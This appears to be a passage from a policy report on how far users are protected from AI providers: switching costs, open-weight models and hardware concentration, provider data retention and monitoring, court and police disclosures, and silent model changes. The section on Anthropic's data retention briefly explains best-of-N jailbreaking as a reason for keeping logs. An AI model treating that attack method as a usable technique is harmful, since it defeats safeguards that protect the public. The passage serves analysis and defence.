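Market shares are not enough to establish how well being able to switch providers protects users, because they mostly reflect the choices of customers whom no provider wanted to lose. Researchers could test this directly by following users whom a provider had cut off and recording how many were doing comparable work through another provider within a week, how much the switch cost and what they lost. Switching would look like effective protection if nearly all of them recovered for less than, say, a month's spending on AI.

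The same study should measure how often a second provider rejected people whom the first had banned for lawful work. If the second provider rejects 2% of all applicants but 40% of those with an earlier ban, the two providers' decisions are not independent, and the risks in the first column of the table are far too low. Firms can test part of this themselves by switching off access to their main provider for a day and seeing what still runs.

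Exit should also change what providers do. OpenAI's decision to halve the usage in its $200 plan could test this. If many subscribers left and the company then restored the allowance, that would be evidence that losing customers constrains providers. But that evidence would come from customers who pay $200 a month. Any study would need to report separately on people whom providers have little commercial reason to keep, such as free users, small charities and journalists who write about AI companies, because a good average could hide that they had nowhere to go.

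## Whether open weights disperse power

The main argument for open weights is that a nurse turned away by every AI company can still put her question to a model whose weights are on her own computer. Critics agree that nobody can easily take her copy away, but they object that a few companies still own most of the chips and data centres, run the main download site, and decide whether she will ever have a newer model to download.

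### What a downloaded copy secures

A self-hosted model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot revoke, monitor or change it. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 from 12 June until 1 July, according to *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), a monthly report by the cloud company Vercel on the requests it passes on to AI providers. On 16 June the Chinese developer Z.ai began offering GLM 5.2, an open-weight model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. If Z.ai had stopped serving GLM 5.2 a week later, anyone with a copy could have kept running it.

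Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights does not depend on a vendor's policies or finances. The same reasoning works for a hospital or a newspaper if the program that runs the model does not report back to its maker and if it runs on a machine the institution owns, because a cloud company can end a lease. Anyone with the weights can also adapt them without permission, including a criminal who wants to remove the safeguards.

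Open weights may also protect people who never download anything, because they give customers an alternative that limits what a hosted provider can charge:

closed model's price ≤ open model's price + value of the closed model's extra quality + cost of switching

Suppose a firm uses a closed model but could do its work on an open one for $100 a month. If the closed model's better answers are worth $60 a month to the firm, and switching would cost the equivalent of $40 a month, the closed provider can charge up to $200 a month before the firm gains by leaving. Burdensome terms lower that limit. If the provider insists on keeping the firm's records for ten years, and the firm would pay $30 a month to avoid that, the provider can charge at most $170.

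### How tight the price ceiling is

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many AI providers through one interface. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed about 80% of its tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, although the open models' scores were about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions.

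Competition between hosts helps explain the low price of open models. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, and each could undercut the others. Only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests Anthropic set it.

Many customers paid more for closed models that did worse than open ones on the usual tests. Qwen 235B, an open model from Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science and programming questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving customers from closed models to better and cheaper open ones would have cut average prices by about 70%. Either the closed models had qualities that the tests missed, or switching was expensive. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they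 more widely used?*, Nagle says that companies build tools around one closed model, and that rebuilding them is expensive in the short run.

Open models therefore put a ceiling on closed prices in 2025, but a high one. It is harder to say how much higher closed prices would have been without any open models. Nagle and Yue calculate that if open models had vanished, their users would have paid more for closed substitutes, by an amount equal to 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue. This assumes that closed providers would have kept their prices the same, so it leaves out any increase that the loss of open competition would have allowed.

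Open models have since gained a much larger share of usage. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight developers' share of tokens on Vercel's service rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that this share reached a record 62% on 22 August. The 80% figure for closed models came from OpenRouter, but it no longer holds there. The investor Tunguz found that open models produced 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify.

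Spending has moved less. Open-weight developers took 8.6% of spending on Vercel's service in July, while Anthropic alone took 65%. The average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from other developers, up from 3.4 times in June, partly because the expensive Fable 5 had returned. Vercel says customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so many of those who stayed with Anthropic presumably thought the better model was worth the money. The ceiling seems to hold prices down for routine work but has little effect where customers want the best model available.

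A larger market share for open models does not by itself mean that more people control their AI. Vercel's volume and spending figures include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese developers serving their own models. A firm that sends its work to DeepSeek's servers is still using a hosted model, though it can move to another host of the same weights without rewriting its instructions.

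### The hardware bill

Most people use open models through a host because the best ones need a lot of memory. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters (the individual values in the weights) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Engineers compress a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits.

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how llama.cpp, a free program written by Georgi Gerganov, made local AI practical. When Meta released its first LLaMA models in 2023, its code assumed an expensive Nvidia graphics card. Llama.cpp could run the models on an ordinary processor and store each weight in 4 bits, so a model with 7 billion parameters fitted in an ordinary computer's memory.

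Larger models still need specialist hardware. The table counts the 80 GB data-centre cards needed to hold a model's weights at 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Minimum number of 80 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LLaMA model | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | None; an ordinary computer will do |
| OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
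| A still larger model | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 18 |

These are minimums, because the machine also needs working memory for each conversation, and long documents or many simultaneous users can require a lot of it. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, since the next token may need a different 32 billion.

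Rental prices for such cards vary with the contract and the month. At an assumed $2 an hour, one card costs $48 a day if it runs continuously. The number of tokens it must process to be worth renting is the rent divided by the price per token that a host would charge. Using the 2025 averages from Nagle and Yue:

- Against closed models at $1.86 per million tokens, the card breaks even at about 26 million tokens a day, or 300 a second.
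- Against hosted open models at $0.23, it breaks even at about 209 million tokens a day, or 2,400 a second.

If the rent doubles, these break-even volumes double too. The averages use the price for reading a prompt, but providers charge more for writing an answer. In November 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Generating long texts would therefore lower a user's break-even volume, though having to pay an engineer to maintain the machine would raise it.

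A tax adviser who makes 330 requests a month, with about 3,000 tokens in each, uses about a million tokens. A competitive host of open models would charge her about 23 cents for them. Renting a GPU to run a model herself, for eight hours on each of 22 working days, would cost $352. The host can charge so much less because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of many customers.

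People therefore pay for self-hosting mostly to have control, much as they pay for insurance. Renting one card full-time costs $1,440 a month at the assumed rate, which a regional newspaper might pay to keep its sources out of a provider's logs. Few newspapers would pay $25,920 a month for eighteen cards.

Download figures show that few people run very large models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Between 2023 and 2025, the average size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters to 20.8 billion. The median grew only from 326 million to 406 million, so a minority of users with powerful machines account for most of the increase. Text-generation models made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Many of the rest were tools for making images or for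 sorting and searching text, so people who download an open model often don't get anything like ChatGPT.

### What stays concentrated

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known argument against treating openness as dispersal of power in *Nature* in 2024. Lee and colleagues, who include Widder, restate its central claim that even the most open model does not let people participate meaningfully as long as a few firms control the computing power needed to train and run models. A start-up can download a model for free but may still have to rent machines from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. It also relies on someone else to collect the data and pay for the training of the next model.

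AI hardware is concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Gomes adds that falling prices do not remove other countries' dependence on foreign providers. A country that buys cheap answers from a foreign service needs fewer chips of its own, but the provider can still cut off its access.

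Still, the critique applies more strongly to making models than to running them. Nvidia's strength as a chip seller lets it charge a great deal for new cards, but gives it little control over cards it has already sold. Hardware for local use also comes from a wider range of companies than hardware for data centres, where Nvidia takes 80% to 90% of revenue, according to an estimate cited by Lee and colleagues. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 types of hardware, including chips from Apple, AMD, Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm. Versions for Nvidia's software made up 24.3% of the downloads labelled by hardware type.

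The same study also found concentration in the software used to run downloaded models. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. The share written by individuals with no corporate tie fell from about 65% in the early months to about 30% by 2026. Company engineers and the project's core team wrote most of the rest.

Nvidia's contributions to llama.cpp bear on who controls local AI. Llama.cpp can use Vulkan, a standard meant to work with any company's graphics chips. Nvidia contributed almost nothing to the Vulkan code until late 2024, but by 2026 it was making about half of the changes. One of these added support for a feature that exists only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers could follow.

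If llama.cpp grew quickly, individuals could have written more changes each year even as their share fell. Nvidia's engineers may only have made the program faster for the many people who own Nvidia cards. The project also has an MIT licence, so dissatisfied users can copy the code and develop it separately, which nobody can do with ChatGPT.

A new model design often needs new code before llama.cpp can load it, and the company that publishes the model seldom writes that code. Across 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each, the median number contributed by the model's own developer was zero. The core team and volunteers did most of the work, so they largely decide which new models run well on home computers, and how soon.

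### One buyer for the download site

In February 2026, Hugging Face hired Gerganov and his colleagues, who maintain the leading program for running open models at home. The code stayed open. On 3 September, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). If the sale goes through, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, will own the main site for open models and employ Gerganov's team.

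Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers would not need Nvidia hardware to use the site, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Critics answered that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own chips. That worry is plausible because Nvidia gained influence over the Vulkan code without owning anything.

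The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027, so its effects can only be predicted for now.

A download site is easier to replace than a chip factory, because other sites can host the same files. Its influence comes more from convenience than from being hard to replace. Lee and colleagues show that Hugging Face's engineers added features to llama.cpp that load models directly from the Hugging Face site and convert them from its formats. Users who stick with the defaults will first see the models that Hugging Face makes easy to find.

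### Who decides whether there is a next model

A company that publishes one model has no duty to publish the next, and can attach stricter terms if it does. Longpre and colleagues found that models requiring users to accept conditions or give information first, such as Meta's Llama series, had grown from almost none to 3.6% of downloads by 2025. Licences that require users to credit the developer also became more common. But models with licences for open use still accounted for 55.1% of downloads, so terms had tightened only modestly by then.

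Models whose developers had made their training data available fell from 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 to about 39% in 2025. More users therefore lack the data their model was trained on and depend on the original developer for a successor.

That dependence is less troubling if there are many developers. Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of developers' shares of downloads. A market split evenly between two developers scores 0.5, and one split evenly among ten scores 0.1. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. The index then fell sharply as hobbyists and online groups adapted image generators, and by 2024 developers outside the top twenty had more than half of all downloads. The index began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had 14% of downloads in the latest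 year, while three groups that mainly repackage other people's models for easier use had more than 22%.

The study counts only downloads of models less than a year old, to exclude old software that automatically fetches the same files. This filter is sensible for measuring popularity, but it means the figures cannot show how many people rely on older copies. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which gave them unusually good data and a stake in the subject.

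The index's rise in 2025 is more a warning than proof of a new monopoly. Llama.cpp added support for nine new Chinese models in the last quarter of 2025 and seven more in the first quarter of 2026, so users dissatisfied with one laboratory had several others to turn to. But these laboratories are all subject to the same government, and an order from Beijing could stop them all from publishing models.

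How long a company keeps publishing open models depends partly on why it publishes them. Nvidia, which its chief executive Jensen Huang calls the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, benefits from free models because people need chips to run them. That incentive should last as long as Nvidia sells chips to people who run other companies' models. A laboratory that publishes to win attention has less reason to continue once it has paying customers.

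Grogan is more optimistic, arguing that training is becoming cheap enough for newcomers to replace anyone who stops. He cites a reported cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek's R1. Such figures often cover only the final training run and leave out salaries, failed experiments and hardware purchases, so this one does not show that an organisation could start from nothing for $6 million. Still, R1 suggests that a well-funded laboratory outside the established American companies can produce a strong model, and a few such laboratories may be enough.

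### Keeping a model and keeping up

Downloading a model's weights almost guarantees that a user can keep using that model, but keeping up with the frontier requires someone to continue publishing models nearly as good as the best hosted ones.

So far, developers have kept releasing open models that match the best closed ones within months. Nagle and Yue measured how long open models took to match the best closed model's score on a science test, and found that the average fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. *Inference is Accelerating*, an August 2026 report by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts the lag at about six months, because GLM 5.2 scored roughly the same on a broader index as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had half a year earlier. The two figures use different tests, so they do not show that the lag has grown. Even a constant six-month lag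 would leave open models further behind in capability if the leading models improved twice as much in six months as they used to.

Because of the lag, open weights disperse power more securely in work where an older model is good enough than in conflicts where the stronger model wins. An adviser who drafts letters with a two-year-old model gets letters as good as they were two years ago, and she can paste in the new tax rules herself. But a bank defending its network may face attackers using the newest model, so a copy that was excellent in the spring may be inadequate by the autumn. Any group trying to resist a government or company with better AI has the same problem.

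Evidence that open releases restrain closed providers even at the top of the market would help the advocates' case most. Researchers could compare closed providers' prices and terms before and after a strong open model appears, for tasks that the open and closed models perform equally well. Anthropic's premium rose in July 2026, the month Moonshot launched Kimi K3. That gives the advocates little support, but one month is too short for customers to renegotiate contracts or rebuild their tools.

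The critics' case would be stronger if the supply of good weights proved fragile. If the leading Chinese laboratories stopped publishing and the lag grew from six months to two years, existing copies would still work, but their owners could no longer compete. The Nvidia purchase may provide a smaller test sooner. If models on Hugging Face started to run noticeably worse on AMD's chips, users might move to another site and a separate version of llama.cpp within a few months, which would show that the concentration critics describe is easy to escape. If most of them bought Nvidia cards instead, that would show the concentration is not easy to escape.

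## What providers can see of their users' activity

The provider of a hosted model holds the records of its use, which would stay on the user's own machine if the model were self-hosted. People disagree about how much that matters. Providers describe monitoring as a modest safety measure in which software scans the traffic, staff read very little of it, and most of the text is deleted within weeks. Critics argue that the records give providers lasting power over users, because whoever holds them can later search them for another purpose, and a court can order the provider to hand them over.

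### From a message to a reader

OpenAI stores two kinds of data from its API. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation. Abuse monitoring logs help the company enforce its rules, and can include prompts, responses and classifier results. A classifier, the kind of model that filters requests, scores each text and flags any that exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

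Scoring messages one at a time misses some attacks. OpenAI's head of product policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about security tools in another. Either question alone could come from an ordinary systems administrator. Software can connect the two only if someone has kept the earlier conversation, so improving detection is a reason to keep more data.

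Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, says that no employee can read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access.

Flagged conversations can also be kept longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a consumer deletes it, but may keep flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A score can therefore outlast the chat by five years, during which nobody can reread the chat to check whether the classifier was right.

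### Who gets which terms

How long providers keep user data depends heavily on the type of customer. The table compares several services. The Claude API terms come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*, the Azure terms from a Microsoft moderator's post, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), and the Gemini terms from Google's 2025 privacy notice. The Azure and Gemini terms may have changed since 2025.

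| Service | How long the provider normally keeps chats or requests | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Gemini app (2025) | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes them |
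| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| Azure OpenAI (2025) | Up to 30 days | No storage for customers with approval for modified monitoring |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | Not kept | Suspected child abuse images; features that need storage |
| Claude API, zero retention | Not kept after the answer goes out | Up to 2 years if flagged; features that need storage |

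Under zero data retention, the provider processes a request without storing the text. Its filters still score each request during processing, so a customer who breaks a rule can lose access.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero retention only to business customers they approve. According to Axios, it does not cover OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. A tax adviser on a $20 plan can't negotiate for it as a bank can, even if her clients' letters are just as confidential.

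Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025, using California's privacy law as their framework. All six companies appeared to train models on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. Policies show what companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do. It can also be hard to tell what a company's policy is. For example, Anthropic states on one page that it deletes API data within 30 days, and on a later one that it does not retain conversation content by default.

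### Studying a million conversations at once

Providers can also analyse their users' conversations in bulk. In December 2024, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system they had run on a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Claude summarised each conversation, leaving out identifying details, software grouped similar summaries, and Claude described each group. Clio discarded groups that were too small, and Claude checked the remaining descriptions for private information. Web and mobile app development was the largest use, at over 10% of conversations. When the team tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

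Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts that were writing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Stopping such a network requires identifying the accounts in it, so enforcement cannot fully preserve the anonymity that protects people in research. Anthropic's later Economic Index reports use Clio to study how people use AI at work, and in September 2025 they also began to cover API traffic.

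OpenAI studied how people use its chatbot in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, leaving out users who had opted out of training or said they were under 18. Software removed personal details, and models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so the researchers never read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year.

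The team also matched about 130,000 users to outside data on their jobs, using a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. These are serious safeguards, but OpenAI set them itself and could change them. Software that can sort messages by occupation could also sort them by employer or political opinion, and report on individuals.

### Twenty million chats in a copyright suit

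The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally promised to erase within 30 days.

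The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds but had to keep saving new logs until 26 September 2025.

The publishers then sought 120 million logs, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. It later offered to search that sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to the case. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The judges considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order enough to protect users.

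Removing names from a text does not always hide who wrote it. For example, a letter about the tax affairs of the only dentist in a small town still identifies the dentist. The people whose chats were in the sample were not parties to the case, and most had no practical way to object.

The case shows that a court can override a provider's promise to delete data. Zero-retention customers were much better protected because there were no stored chats to preserve. Parties to smaller civil cases can also obtain user data. OpenAI (2026) publishes instructions for lawyers who want to serve a subpoena, and says it will notify users before disclosure where legally possible and appropriate.

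### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI resisted handing over chats in New York, but in Canada it was criticized for not sharing them. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for possible violence about eight months earlier, and the company had banned it without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

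OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter from ChatGPT, and only OpenAI knew why. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she kept using the service through a second account, which OpenAI found only after police announced her name.

OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for contacting police, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Seek Your Sounds. It also argued that over-enforcement can cause distress, for example when police turn up at someone's home. After the shooting, the company gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police information about her use of ChatGPT. Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police, but British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", DW reports.

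Victims' families sued in California, partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Its central allegation, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, is that OpenAI's reviewers read the chats, judged the risk credible and recommended telling the authorities, but the company's leaders refused. The complaint also says OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to share data with governments to protect the public. OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it.

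OpenAI's worry about false alarms is reasonable. Suppose 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT and one in a million, or 1,200 people, are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would flag 1,080 planners and about 120,000 innocent people. If OpenAI sent every flag to the police, more than 99% of the people it reported would be innocent.

This is a good argument against reporting people based on a classifier alone, but a much weaker defence of the conduct the province alleges, because human reviewers had already read the chats and separated this account from the false alarms. If the allegation is true, monitoring worked and the failure came afterwards, when a few executives made a public safety decision that nobody outside the company could review.

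OpenAI still controlled much of the evidence after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia asked to see the chats and OpenAI refused, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The refusal may protect privacy or OpenAI's legal position, but it means the province has to argue its case without having read the chats.

### Thirty days of Fable 5

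Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. To use it, businesses that had zero data retention for other models had to let Anthropic, or the cloud company hosting the model, store their Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic already stored consumers' chats, so nothing changed for them.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic wanted to catch attacks spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each version may look like a harmless failure unless the provider can examine them together. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued when the export-control order took the model offline that month, that retention let it "research and mitigate jailbreaks". It considered perfect resistance to jailbreaks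 impossible for now, so it wanted to detect the successful ones quickly.

This is a good reason for somebody to keep the data, but not necessarily Anthropic. On Amazon's cloud, for example, Amazon keeps the prompts for human safety review and doesn't have to share them with Anthropic, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it said the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule, and on 19 August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across conversations stored on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of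 a suspected violation but do not see the conversations.

Anthropic soon offered something similar. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, sends flags to the customer's staff, and does not require Anthropic employees to review them. More than 100 customers, including large American banks, helped design it. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention until the system was ready.

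This is some of the best evidence that competition can restrain a provider's monitoring, although Anthropic attributes the change to its work with customers and does not mention OpenAI. The customers who benefited were large firms with privacy obligations and money to spend. They could also lose their new terms, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may modify or withdraw the temporary arrangement. OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers if it gives them written notice.

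When customers store their own logs, the provider also still decides what the automated systems look for. A bank can keep its logs encrypted with its own keys and still depend on Anthropic's definition of misuse. Encrypted and confidential inference, which aims to hide requests from the machine's operator during processing, would further limit what the provider can see.

### How often governments ask for data

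Governments have made few requests relative to the number of users, but the number of requests is rising quickly. The table shows how many requests each company received and, in brackets, how many led to disclosure, where the company has published that figure.

| Company and period | Account details | Content, such as chats | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
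| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed the content of 84 accounts, about one in ten million of its weekly users at the time. Anthropic had no requests in early 2025, but by the end of the year it had received some, including seven to preserve data from 29 accounts while agencies sought legal authority to see it.

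These figures exclude civil suits, so the 20 million chats in the New York case do not appear in them. Anthropic can report national security requests only in broad bands and after a delay; its range for 2024 is 0 to 99. The figures also exclude reports that companies make without a request. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, so most of these disclosures began with OpenAI's own scanning.

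### What an auditor could check

Providers have been documented retaining users' chats, scanning them automatically, having staff review them, and disclosing them to courts and police. Nobody has publicly shown that a provider read a critic's chats in order to retaliate, or searched a customer's prompts for business secrets, though providers have the means to do both. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, and later asked it to edit status reports on other covert campaigns. Exposing such a campaign is a public service, but staff could use the same methods to work out what a journalist was investigating.

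Companies' published reports cannot rule this out. EU law requires OpenAI to report on its content moderation, including its automated tools and its responses to government orders, but the figures are totals that the company compiles itself. To check, an independent auditor would need to see the internal log of who opened which conversation and why.

An auditor could check deletion by sending messages that contain unique phrases and searching the provider's storage and backups for them after 30 days. Misuse by staff is harder to check for. If the auditor examined 3,000 randomly chosen instances of staff access and found none improper, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. With 100,000 instances a year, nearly 100 could still be improper, and a provider that wanted to watch its critics would need only a few.

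A better test would start with the people and organizations most likely to be targeted. Journalists, campaigners and rival firms could volunteer their account names to the auditor, who would check whether staff opened their conversations more often than those of similar users, and read the stated reason each time. The auditor should also examine cases where reviewers recommended calling the police and managers refused. If the audit found no misuse, that would support the providers' claim that they use monitoring modestly. But critics object that a provider could use the same records differently next year, so the audit would have to be repeated by someone the provider could not dismiss.

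## How hosted models change or disappear under their users

A tax adviser who has spent months learning to get good letters from a hosted model may suddenly find that the same instructions produce worse ones. The provider may have changed the model, or the software around it, without changing the model's name. It may also remove the model.

### How behaviour changes under one name

In 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to make its answers read more naturally and use fewer long bullet lists, The Decoder reports. The model's name stayed the same, and users can rarely tell whether such an update changes the weights or the system instructions.

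New system instructions alone can greatly change how a hosted model behaves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, reached users on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to pseudo-science, records a further unannounced update to Grok in November 2025.

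A provider can also add a filter that blocks questions the model answered the day before, compress the weights to save money, or route requests to another model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. Google documented that switch.

Some changes are accidental. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers since early August. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand. Users had complained for weeks before it found the causes. Its own tests had missed the faults, and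 its privacy rules made them harder to trace by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of drift. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on several tasks. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, half of which were, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

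The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so, in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version usually wrote just "[No]", so its answers averaged four characters. It labeled about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime), so it got nearly all the composites right and nearly all the primes wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the paper's first version, which tested only primes, had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. A model that always answers "composite" scores zero on a list of primes and 100% on a list of composites, though its grasp of mathematics is the same. The paper's later version, which tested both kinds of number, supports their point, since it traces much of the fall to the June model's failure to follow the instruction to reason. The test therefore does not show that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics,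 but the change in its behaviour was still a problem for any firm whose software relied on the March answers.

Any measurement of drift also has to allow for chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found that a single version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one check and 7.0% in another.

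### What a dated version fixes

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI offered both through its API under dated names. Developers can "pin" their software to a dated version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which should keep the same weights until the provider retires it. If the name has no date, the provider can redirect it to newer weights. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an undated API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. People who use the chat app can choose only from the models on its menu.

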